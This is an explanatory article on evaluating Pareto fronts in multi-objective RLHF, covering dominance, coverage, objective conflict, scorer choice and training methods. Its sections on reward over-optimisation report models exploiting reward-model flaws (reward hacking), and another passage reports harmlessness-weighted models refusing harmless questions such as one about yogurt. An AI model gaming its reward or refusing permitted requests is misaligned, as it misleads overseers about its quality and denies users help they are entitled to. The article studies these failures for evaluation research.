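# Measuring Pareto fronts and trade-off coverage in multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback

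## What a Pareto front shows about a model trained on several rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Multi-objective RLHF does this for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These qualities often conflict. For example, a model that answers every question in full will sometimes answer one it should have refused. Users also differ in the balance they want, so researchers usually look for a range of good compromises rather than one best model. They judge that range by its Pareto front, which is the set of results that cannot improve on one quality without getting worse on another.

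### From comparisons to a reward vector

RLHF begins with annotators, who see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. From these comparisons developers train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, with higher numbers for the kind of response that annotators chose. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the probability of a choice to the difference between the two scores. Developers then train the language model itself to maximise

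$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response and $r$ is the reward model. The language model $\pi$ is a "policy" that assigns a probability to each possible response. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

The zero point of a reward model is arbitrary because only differences between scores matter in training. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove in *Panacea* that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that the same holds for weighted combinations of several reward models. A helpfulness score of 7 therefore means little unless it is compared with another model's score from the same reward model on the same prompts.

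RLHF typically trains one reward model on all the feedback, as *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from several human teachers, points out. Zhong and colleagues show that when annotators weigh the qualities differently, training on their pooled labels amounts to training with the average weight $\sum_h p^h\lambda_i^h$, where $p^h$ is the share of the data that annotator $h$ labels and $\lambda_i^h$ is the weight that annotator gives quality $i$. If half the labels come from people who put 0.9 of the weight on helpfulness, and half from people who put 0.1 on it, the model learns a weight of 0.5, which none of them hold. The proof makes the optimistic assumption that annotators agree about each individual quality and differ only in their weights. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a single reward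 follows the majority and ignores a minority whose preferences conflict with it.

The remedy is to collect feedback separately for each quality, or objective, and to keep the scores apart. Each objective $i$ then has its own scorer $r_i$, usually a reward model, though another language model or a human panel can do the same job. A language model's result is a reward vector, the list of its average scores:

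$$\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\left(J_1(\pi),\dots,J_m(\pi)\right),\qquad J_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[r_i(x,y)\right]$$

In practice the average runs over a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts, and the drift penalty plays no part in it.

### Stating a balance

A preference vector expresses the balance a user wants. It holds one weight per objective, $\mathbf{w}=(w_1,\dots,w_m)$, with every $w_i\ge 0$ and $\sum_i w_i=1$. With helpfulness first and harmlessness second, $(0.8, 0.2)$ describes a user who cares mostly about helpfulness. The weights turn a reward vector back into one number, the weighted sum:

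$$J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(\pi)=\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$$

Most existing training pipelines optimise this sum for one fixed choice of weights and need a new training run for every other choice, according to *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025). The result is a family of separate models, one for each weight, like the family Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) train in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. A steerable model is instead a single model that takes the preference vector as an input and changes its behaviour to match. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the vector into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful").

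On a chart the two look alike. A researcher picks a preference grid, a finite set of preference vectors such as $(0,1), (0.1,0.9), \dots, (1,0)$, measures one reward vector for each, and plots the points. But the points do not mean the same thing. Someone who owns a family of models can look at the measured scores and choose whichever model suits, and it makes no difference which weights produced it. The user of a steerable model usually states a preference and has to take what comes back. If the model returns a very cautious answer to a request for helpfulness, it is no comfort that the helpful answer was available under some other setting. (An operator could measure the model first and relabel the settings, but somebody has to do that work.)

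This example uses made-up numbers to illustrate the definitions. Two steerable models, A and B, each answer the same prompts at five preference vectors. Each pair of scores lists helpfulness first and harmlessness second, and higher is better for both.

| Weight on helpfulness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 9) | (4, 8) |
| 0.25 | (3, 8) | (4, 8) |
| 0.5 | (5, 6) | (6, 7) |
| 0.75 | (7, 4) | (7, 5) |
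| 1 | (9, 1) | (7, 5) |

At equal weights, A's result has a weighted sum of $0.5\times5+0.5\times6=5.5$, and B's has 6.5. At a weight of 1 on helpfulness, A's is higher, at 9 compared with 7 for B.

### Dominance and the front

One reward vector dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{u}\succ\mathbf{v}\iff u_i\ge v_i\ \text{for all } i\ \text{ and }\ u_j>v_j\ \text{for some } j$$

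So $(6,7)$ dominates $(5,6)$, and $(7,5)$ dominates $(7,4)$ despite the tie on helpfulness. Neither $(5,6)$ nor $(7,4)$ dominates the other. Any two models can be ordered by a single reward, but several rewards give only a partial order, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Choosing between two undominated models takes extra information about what the user values.

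The true Pareto front contains every policy that no possible policy dominates. If $\Pi$ is the set of policies that a given kind of model could in principle express, then

$$\mathrm{PF}(\Pi)=\{\pi\in\Pi:\ \text{no } \pi'\in\Pi \text{ has } \mathbf{J}(\pi')\succ\mathbf{J}(\pi)\}$$

Nobody can compute this set for a language model. What researchers plot is the empirical front, which applies the same test to a finite set $S$ of measured reward vectors:

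$$F(S)=\{\mathbf{v}\in S:\ \text{no } \mathbf{u}\in S \text{ has } \mathbf{u}\succ\mathbf{v}\}$$

Whether a point lies on the empirical front depends on which other points are in the set. All five of A's points lie on A's own front, since none of them dominates another. When B's points are added to the set, only $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$ from A remain on the front. The pooled front is then $(1,9), (4,8), (6,7), (7,5), (9,1)$. Adding points from a later model could remove any of these.

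In one experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness, Zhong and colleagues trained eleven models, one for each preference vector on the grid. Researchers commonly treat such a set as the upper bound on what a method that uses less compute can reach, because each model gets a whole training run to itself. But the steerable model in the same experiment produced a better front. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other. The eleven models therefore cannot have been on the true front, at least as the reward models scored them.

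### Supported points

Many training methods maximise weighted sums, so it matters which parts of a front a weighted sum can reach. A point is supported if it maximises the weighted sum for some preference vector:

$$\pi \text{ is supported}\iff \text{there is a } \mathbf{w} \text{ with } \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(\pi)\ge\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{J}(\pi')\ \text{for all } \pi'\in\Pi$$

Lee and colleagues require every weight in $\mathbf{w}$ to be above zero, which ensures that every supported point is on the front. If a weight is zero, its objective doesn't affect the weighted sum, so a dominated model can tie for the highest sum. For example, models that score $(9,1)$ and $(9,2)$ both have the top weighted sum of 9 at the preference vector $(1,0)$, although the second dominates the first.

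A policy can be on the Pareto front without maximising any weighted sum of the rewards. Suppose the only available policies score $(1,9)$, $(4,5)$ and $(9,1)$, where the first score is helpfulness. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on the other reward, the middle policy has a weighted sum of $5-w$, while the better of the other two never falls below 5 and reaches 9 at $w=0$. No preference vector therefore selects the middle policy, which lies in a non-convex part of the front, and a method that maximises weighted sums will miss it however fine the grid of weights.

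It is less clear whether real language models have such dents. Zhong and colleagues prove that the set of achievable reward vectors has no dents if policies can be mixed freely. For example, tossing a fair coin for each prompt to choose between the $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$ policies gives an average of $(5,5)$, which dominates $(4,5)$. When every such mixture is available, weighted sums can reach the whole front. The proof assumes that the model can express any distribution over responses, which Lee and colleagues call an idealisation for any single set of parameters.

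Mixing also has a drawback that the reward vector does not show. A user who gets one reckless answer for every timid one has the same average scores as a user who gets two moderate answers, but may be much less happy. Hayes and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where patients judge the outcome they receive and would probably object to a random choice of medicine. Their guide therefore separates problems in which value depends on the average outcome from those in which it depends on each single outcome. A front built from average scores fits the first kind of problem.

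### Three meanings of coverage

Papers in this field often claim that a method "covers" the trade-offs. In the theory, Hayes and colleagues define a coverage set as one that contains, for every way a user might value the objectives, at least one policy that is optimal for that user. If users value the objectives by a weighted sum, the set must contain an optimal policy for every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$. No experiment on a language model can confirm that a set meets this definition, because that would require comparing it with all possible policies. Experimenters therefore use three looser meanings.

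Extent is how far the front reaches towards the extremes of each objective. Gaps are stretches between neighbouring points where a method offers no solutions. The wider optimisation literature also separates the two. Li, Chen and Yao (2020), in *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?*, list spread (the size of the region a set covers) and uniformity (how evenly its points lie) as separate aspects of quality, alongside closeness to the true front and the number of distinct undominated points. *An Analysis of the Preferences of Distribution Indicators in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) treats spread and uniformity as complementary and uses "coverage" only for spread.

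The remaining meaning of "coverage" is whether a user who asks for a given balance of rewards gets a result that suits it. Tsoi and Dönmez use the word this way. They find that neither picking nor merging already trained models to fit a new weight consistently gives a close match to a model trained directly at that weight.

A method can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, because each depends on different features of the data. Two models at $(1,9)$ and $(9,1)$ have a large extent but also a large gap, while ten models packed between $(5,6)$ and $(6,5)$ have small gaps but little extent. The shape of the front does not show how a model responds to stated preferences. If a faulty version of model A had its settings reversed, a user who wants only harmlessness would get $(9,1)$ and a user who wants only helpfulness would get $(1,9)$, the opposite of what each asked for. The plotted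 front would still be identical to A's.

Published results show the same kind of split. In one two-objective experiment, Zhong and colleagues compared their steerable model with Rewarded Soups, a method that blends the parameters of models trained on one objective each. Rewarded Soups did better on both measures of how evenly the points lay, with 890 against 5,333 on one and 90 against 276 on the other (lower is better). The steerable model did better on hypervolume, the area that a front dominates, with 840 against 519. Rewarded Soups may have done better on evenness partly because its front was short, which would put the same number of points closer together.

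A front can also be short because there is little trade-off to cover, even if the method works well. Lee and colleagues tried a summarisation task in which the two reward models ranked responses almost independently of each other. Their steerable model collapsed onto a single point, with nearly identical responses at every preference vector, and even separately trained models spread out only slightly.

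Some older papers use "coverage" to compare two fronts rather than describe one. In *Momentum-based Gradient Methods in Multi-Objective Recommendation* (2020), it is the fraction of one front's points that another front dominates or equals. By this measure, B covers three fifths of A, and A covers none of B.

Those fractions follow from the table, where B's $(4,8)$ dominates A's $(3,8)$, B's $(6,7)$ dominates A's $(5,6)$, and B's $(7,5)$ dominates A's $(7,4)$. No point of A dominates any point of B. But B has no point as extreme as A's $(1,9)$ or $(9,1)$, and its helpfulness runs only from 4 to 7, while A's runs from 1 to 9. B also gives one result at weights 0 and 0.25 and another at 0.75 and 1, so its five settings produce only three distinct behaviours. A's results move in the requested direction each time the weight changes.

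Under Li and colleagues' strict test, one set is better than another if every point in the worse set has a counterpart in the better set that is at least as good on all objectives, and the reverse does not hold. Neither set passes, because B has no counterpart for A's two extreme points and A has none for any of B's points. Averages and best scores also favor different sets. B has higher averages (5.6 for helpfulness and 6.6 for harmlessness, against 5.0 and 5.6), while A has higher best scores (9 and 9, against 7 and 8). A developer has reason to pick B if users want moderate balances, or A if the model must also serve users at the extremes.

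## Choosing objectives that conflict and scorers that can be trusted

A Pareto front is worth measuring only if the objectives compete, since otherwise one model can serve every user. The choice of scorer matters just as much, because a language model can learn to earn high scores from one reward model without becoming more useful. Researchers can check for both problems, and checking for conflict takes little compute because it comes before any multi-objective training.

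### Measuring conflict

Some preference datasets contain pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a score for each response on each objective. Two objectives conflict on a pair if they favor different responses. The preference-pair conflict rate is the share of pairs on which this happens, leaving out ties:

$$c=\frac{\text{pairs on which the two objectives favor different responses}}{\text{pairs with no tie on either objective}}$$

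Tsoi and Dönmez use this rate and take the notion of conflict from *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025), in which responses are rewritten to try to reduce conflict.

Conflict rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that 29–44% of pairs conflict on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4, while Tsoi and Dönmez find 16–19% on the same dataset. The first paper counts a pair as conflicting if any two of several objectives disagree, and includes only pairs that its training method selected, which tend to conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez compare two objectives at a time and use all the pairs.

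The conflict rate describes a dataset, and the model in training may write quite different responses. Two other measures therefore use freshly generated text. For the score correlation, Tsoi and Dönmez generate one response per prompt from a reference model, which has learned to imitate good answers but has not yet had any preference training. They score each response on both objectives and take the Pearson correlation of the two lists of scores. Rank agreement is the probability that two scorers put a pair of responses in the same order:

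$$a=\Pr\left[\left(r_1(y)-r_1(y')\right)\left(r_2(y)-r_2(y')\right)>0\right]$$

If three responses score $(8,2)$, $(5,5)$ and $(6,7)$ for helpfulness and harmlessness, the scorers agree on only one of the three pairs, $(5,5)$ and $(6,7)$, so the rank agreement is one third, compared with 50% by chance. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so the two reward models can have different units. If there are no ties, it equals one minus the conflict rate on the same set of pairs.

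Rank agreement between two objectives depends on which model's responses are scored. If one point on a two-objective front scores higher than another on the first objective, it scores lower on the second, so the average scores of model A in the running example would necessarily give a rank agreement of zero. Lee and colleagues avoid this by scoring responses from a model that nobody has optimised for either objective. For image generators, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) found that agreement between scorers varied with how the generator had been trained.

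With one response per prompt, the score correlation reflects differences between prompts as well as between answers. Some prompts are easy to answer both helpfully and honestly, and others are hard, so the two scores can rise and fall together even if the more helpful answer to any given prompt is the less honest one. Preference training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so a high correlation is weaker evidence of compatibility than a low conflict rate.

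### What the measures predict

Lee and colleagues calculated rank agreement and Spearman's rank correlation for six combinations of dataset and objectives. The HH-RLHF and BeaverTails datasets contain questions to an assistant, and TL;DR contains Reddit posts to summarise.

| Dataset | Objectives | Rank agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
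| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humor, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| TL;DR | Summary quality (DeBERTa scorer), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

On the assistant tasks, the scorers disagree far more often than they would by chance, so improving one objective usually worsens the other. On summarisation, the scorers are close to independent, so many responses do well on both objectives. Among 10,000 responses, about 100 would be in the top tenth on both. A model can move towards those responses whatever weights the user states.

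Lee and colleagues' steerable model collapsed onto a single point on the summarisation task in the last row of the table. Agreement is almost the same in the row above, but there the steerable model traced a front, although many of its points were dominated by others. An agreement close to 50% is a good reason to expect a short front, but it isn't enough to predict how short.

Tsoi and Dönmez ran a broader test, pairing helpfulness with seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, where people assigned the scores, and three from UltraFeedback. For each pair of objectives, they trained one model for each weighting of the two, using Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. They trained verbosity both towards longer answers and towards shorter ones. ArmoRM, a reward model that rates many qualities at once,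 then scored the models' responses to 400 held-out prompts.

| Second objective | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.981 | 0.027 | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.911 | 0.067 | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.095 | 0.202 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.162 | 0.226 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.162 | 0.774 | None |
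| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.854 | 0.181 | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.879 | 0.164 | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.810 | 0.192 | None |

On HelpSteer the measures predicted the outcome well. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, so a developer has no reason to offer users a choice between them. Brevity conflicted with helpfulness on 77% of pairs and produced a clear trade-off. Answers averaged 41 words with a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness and 275 words with a weight of 0.9, and the longer answers scored much higher for helpfulness. Conflict also depends on which direction counts as better. The two verbosity rows use the same pairs, but the conflict rate is 0.226 when longer answers count as better and 0.774 when shorter ones do.

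The measures failed on UltraFeedback. High correlations and fairly low conflict rates suggested that the objectives would improve together, but every model scored below the reference model on the second objective at every weight.

### Length and repetition

Some of the UltraFeedback models averaged around 970 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model, and more than 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. Greedy decoding was partly responsible, because it always picks the most probable next word and can get stuck in loops. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new answers from the same models with a penalty on repetition and a block on repeated four-token sequences.

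The UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter on average, and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where the reference model had scored 0.43 for helpfulness. The average scores for honesty and instruction-following, along with helpfulness, now exceeded the reference model's new scores at every weight. Changing only the decoding had therefore turned the apparent trade-offs between helpfulness and these two objectives into joint improvements. Truthfulness still fell short at every weight.

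No HelpSteer pair moved by more than 0.036 on average, but small changes can reverse a conclusion. Before the change in decoding, the models trained towards longer answers improved both objectives at one of the six weights. Afterwards, their average scores were higher than the reference model's on both objectives at all six.

This doesn't prove that the UltraFeedback objectives are compatible. The new decoding changed the length, repetition, wording and content of the answers together, and the same reward model scored both versions. The answers may really have become better, since few people want 900 words of repeated text. Or ArmoRM may penalize repetition too heavily on objectives such as honesty. Tsoi and Dönmez say that finding out would require an independent evaluator.

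They also suggest that the source of the labels played a part, because GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback track length more closely than the human scores in HelpSteer do. That is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to establish it. The experiments also used different base models and numbers of training steps, with only one training run per model.

In a follow-up experiment, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the second objective's reward model on only the pairs that conflict. For instruction-following on UltraFeedback, the results came close to a trade-off but didn't reach one. The conflicting pairs were a smaller and different sample, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of conflict. Together, the results support using conflict rate and correlation to choose promising objectives, then checking the trained models' answers.

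### Why the training scorer should not be the judge

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's judgements. Beyond some point, training a language model to score well on it produces responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward over-optimisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the standard demonstration, an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). As training moved the language model further from its starting point, its score from the training reward model kept rising, but its score from a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, rose at first and then fell.

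*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. If two methods train for different lengths of time, they may be at different points on this curve, and the training scorer will tend to overrate whichever trained longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this divergence, but each round helps less.

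An imperfect scorer does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that is wrong by the same amount on every response. It still ranks responses perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring ones does no harm. Errors matter when they favor something training can easily increase, such as length or refusals.

Combining several rewards in a weighted sum adds a further problem, because the sum can rise while something important gets worse. In an experiment in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the combined reward went up while the accuracy of the answers went down. The increase came from the rewards for format and length. A front plots each objective separately, so it would show such a loss if accuracy is among the objectives, but not whether a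 reward model gives high scores to answers that are bad on the objective it is meant to measure.

Over-optimisation is probably worst at the ends of a front, where a single scorer has all the weight and no second objective limits how far the model can exploit it. The ends also determine how far the front extends, so a flawed scorer can make a method appear to cover a wider range than it does.

Many published fronts nevertheless use the same or closely related scorers for training and evaluation. Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, trained models on pairs from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, then scored a front on 100 prompts with a reward model trained on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. *PARM* (2025) treats two open-source reward models as "oracles" for harmlessness and helpfulness. This overlap is reasonable for comparing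 how well methods optimise a given pair of rewards, but claims about helpfulness itself need another scorer.

### Re-scoring with held-out reward models

The simplest check is to rescore the same generated responses with reward models that were not used in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the training scorer and a held-out scorer as a measure of over-optimisation. The size of the gap means little if the two reward models have different zero points or units. Researchers can safely compare whether both scorers rank the methods the same way and whether both show improvement over the same starting model.

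Lee and colleagues ran this check for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Their own steerable model, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both datasets. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) did badly, with a front well inside those of the methods that use reinforcement learning. RiC learns by imitation from responses labelled with their reward scores, and a user steers it by writing target scores into the prompt. Lee and colleagues think this ties it closely to the reward models that supplied the labels.

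That explanation makes sense, though the drop is less surprising than it sounds. RiC already had the smallest hypervolume of the five methods on BeaverTails in Lee and colleagues' main comparison, which used the training scorers, and it stayed last after re-scoring. The more useful result is that MAESTRO kept its lead, since a lead that came only from exploiting the training scorers should have shrunk or disappeared.

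The check also exposed a flaw in the harmlessness scorer for HH-RLHF. When harmlessness had most of the weight, models refused harmless questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The training reward model gave these refusals high scores and the held-out one gave them low scores, sometimes with opposite signs. As a result, the harmlessness-heavy half of every method's front got worse on both objectives under the held-out scorers.

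An error of this kind could change the comparison between models A and B. Suppose A reaches $(1,9)$ by refusing almost everything, and a better scorer lowers that point's harmlessness score from 9 to 5 and leaves all other points unchanged. A's point at $(3,8)$ dominates the new point, $(1,5)$, so A's best harmlessness score falls from 9 to 8, the same as B's.

Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails as the cleaner test because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the right response, but that may not be true of every prompt. One of their own BeaverTails examples asks which animals a person can hunt for fun, a question plenty of people would consider harmless. The model lists deer, ducks and other game when all the weight is on helpfulness, and refuses when it is all on harmlessness. A safer design would mix in prompts that clearly deserve an answer and report how often the model refuses them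 at each preference vector.

The flaw may also affect other papers, because researchers reuse reward models. *MAVIS* (2025) uses the same harmlessness and helpfulness scorers in its experiments on Anthropic's data, though it adds a judge model to compare how well responses balance the two.

### What each kind of scorer can establish

Reward models are consistent and inexpensive to run, so they can score every response at every point on the grid. Their scores can show that one method earns more of a given reward than another under the same conditions, but not that the reward measures what its name suggests. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to see what information they held. The classifiers' accuracy at telling harmful from harmless responses ranged from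 54.5%, barely better than guessing, to 90.9%. UltraRM-13B had the lowest accuracy for harmlessness but the highest for coherence, so a developer should choose a scorer separately for each objective. Even a reward model that does well on this test needs further checks, because its score may not use the information it holds.

As Tsoi and Dönmez point out, comparing two models' scores from the same reward model cancels any constant error. It does not cancel a bias toward long answers if one of the two models writes longer answers. Held-out reward models help only if they have different faults, and they may have learned the same ones from similar data.

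Judge models are general-purpose language models that score responses according to written instructions. A developer can tell one to ignore length or penalize needless refusals, which is not possible with an ordinary reward model. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports that GPT-4's evaluations aligned closely with reward-model scores, but in other cases judge and reward models disagree enough to change which of the evaluated models dominates.

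Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, scored the same models with reward models and with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a judge. Two of the models had trained on a single objective each. (The published table seems to have their labels swapped, since the model labelled for helpfulness has the high harmlessness score.)

| Model | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (reward model) | Helpfulness (judge) | Harmlessness (judge) |
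|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness specialist | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |
| Helpfulness specialist | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |

The reward models' scores show a steep trade-off between the two specialists. The judge, however, scores the helpfulness specialist much higher on helpfulness and only 0.24 lower on harmlessness, a small gap given that scores for individual responses vary by around 2 points. The judge also scores Tan and colleagues' method above the harmlessness specialist on both objectives, so the method dominates that specialist. It doesn't dominate under the reward models, which score the specialist much higher on harmlessness.

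These figures don't show which scorer is right. The harmlessness reward model may have overvalued refusals, or the judge may have given nearly everything a high mark and missed real differences. Even if the two agreed, both could be wrong, because they can share a fault such as a preference for length. When they disagree this much, somebody has to read the responses. Reading also catches problems that don't show up in average scores. *ParetoHqD* (2025), for example, prints responses in which competing methods had collapsed into repeated phrases or extremely short replies.

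Human ratings are the most direct evidence of what people prefer, and the only one of the three that doesn't use a model as a substitute for people. But raters can miss factual errors that are stated confidently, and they often favor longer answers, which is one way reward models acquire the same bias. Raters also disagree with each other, so the average from a small panel may not represent the users a steerable model is supposed to serve.

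Cost is the main obstacle to using human raters. Five methods at eleven preference vectors, with 400 prompts each, produce 22,000 responses, and adding a second objective or a second rater would double the number of ratings. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Tsoi and Dönmez used human raters to check their fronts. A smaller study could still provide much of that check if it sampled responses from the two ends and the middle of each front, along with those on which the automatic scorers differ most. Raters should judge each objective separately and should not know which method or preference vector produced a response.

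## Producing the points: preference grids, training methods and decoding

Each point on a measured front needs a model set up for its preference vector, and methods differ most in how they do this. A developer can train a separate model for every vector, blend a few specialist models, or pass the vector to a single steerable model. This choice determines how much compute each extra point takes and affects where the points fall on the front.

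### The size of the grid

With two objectives, a spacing of 0.1 gives eleven preference vectors. Both Lee and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues use this grid. With $m$ objectives and a spacing of $1/n$, the number of vectors is

$$\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$$

The number of preference vectors in an evenly spaced grid grows quickly with the number of objectives. At a spacing of 0.2, Zhong and colleagues needed 21 vectors for three objectives, 56 for four and 126 for five. For ten objectives they widened the spacing to 0.25 and still had 715. At that spacing, a vector can give weight to at most four objectives, so the grid doesn't represent users who care about all ten. Lee and colleagues tested only 13 vectors for three objectives, spread over the corners, edges and interior of the range.

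### One training run per preference vector

The most direct method is multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted sum of the rewards, once for each preference vector. The drift penalty stays in place, so each run maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

This problem has an exact solution if the policy can be any distribution over responses. For a single prompt, define

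$$\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}\right)$$

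The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$, so $\pi^*_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the unique optimum. Training to this optimum multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its weighted reward. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more this factor differs between responses with high and low weighted reward. A real network only approximates this solution.

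MODPO, the method that Tsoi and Dönmez use, aims at the same optimum. It takes pairs of responses that annotators compared for helpfulness, along with a reward model for the second objective. Let $d$ be the difference between the preferred and the rejected response in $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and let $m$ be the difference in their second reward. At the optimum for a weight $w$ on helpfulness, $\beta d$ equals $w$ times the helpfulness difference plus $(1-w)m$. Solving for the helpfulness difference gives

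$$z=\frac{\beta d-(1-w)\,m}{w}$$

MODPO puts $z$ into the Bradley–Terry model and trains the policy to maximise the probability of the annotators' choices by minimising $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The formula cannot be used at $w=0$, so Tsoi and Dönmez use a model trained on harmlessness alone for that point.

*ParetoHqD* also produces one model per preference vector, but by imitation, fine-tuning each model on a small set of high-scoring responses selected to match the vector's balance of objectives.

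### Blending specialists

A cheaper approach is to train one specialist per objective and combine them. Rewarded Soups averages their parameters in the proportions of the preference vector:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w})=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

The specialists need the same architecture and starting point. Averaging also relies on the model's behaviour changing roughly in proportion to its parameters, which training does not ensure. Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixtures of the objectives, such as $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.3,0.7)$, and adjusts the merging coefficients to account for the mixtures.

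Another option, multi-objective decoding, leaves the parameters alone and mixes the specialists' next-token distributions as they write. The formula for the optimum explains why this should work. If specialist $i$ has reached $\pi_i\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$, then

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{r}(y)/\beta}$$

This is exactly the optimum for $\mathbf{w}$. However, the identity holds for whole responses, and a language model generates one token at a time, so mixing at each token is an approximation. It also requires the specialists to share a vocabulary, and every specialist has to run for every token.

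### Merging compared with direct training

In their second study, Tsoi and Dönmez tested how well a few trained models can stand in for the ones a developer did not train. They used MODPO to train models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, setting the weight on helpfulness to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At each midpoint between adjacent weights, they compared picking the nearest trained model, merging the two neighbouring models, and training a new model directly.

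A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness (higher is better) and a cost model scored them for harm (lower is better). The merged models appear only at the in-between weights.

| Weight on helpfulness | Reward, trained model | Cost, trained model | Reward, merged model | Cost, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | −2.37 | – | – |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 2.10 | – | – |
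| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | 5.82 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | 9.86 | – | – |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | 11.76 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |
| 1 | 8.48 | 13.20 | – | – |

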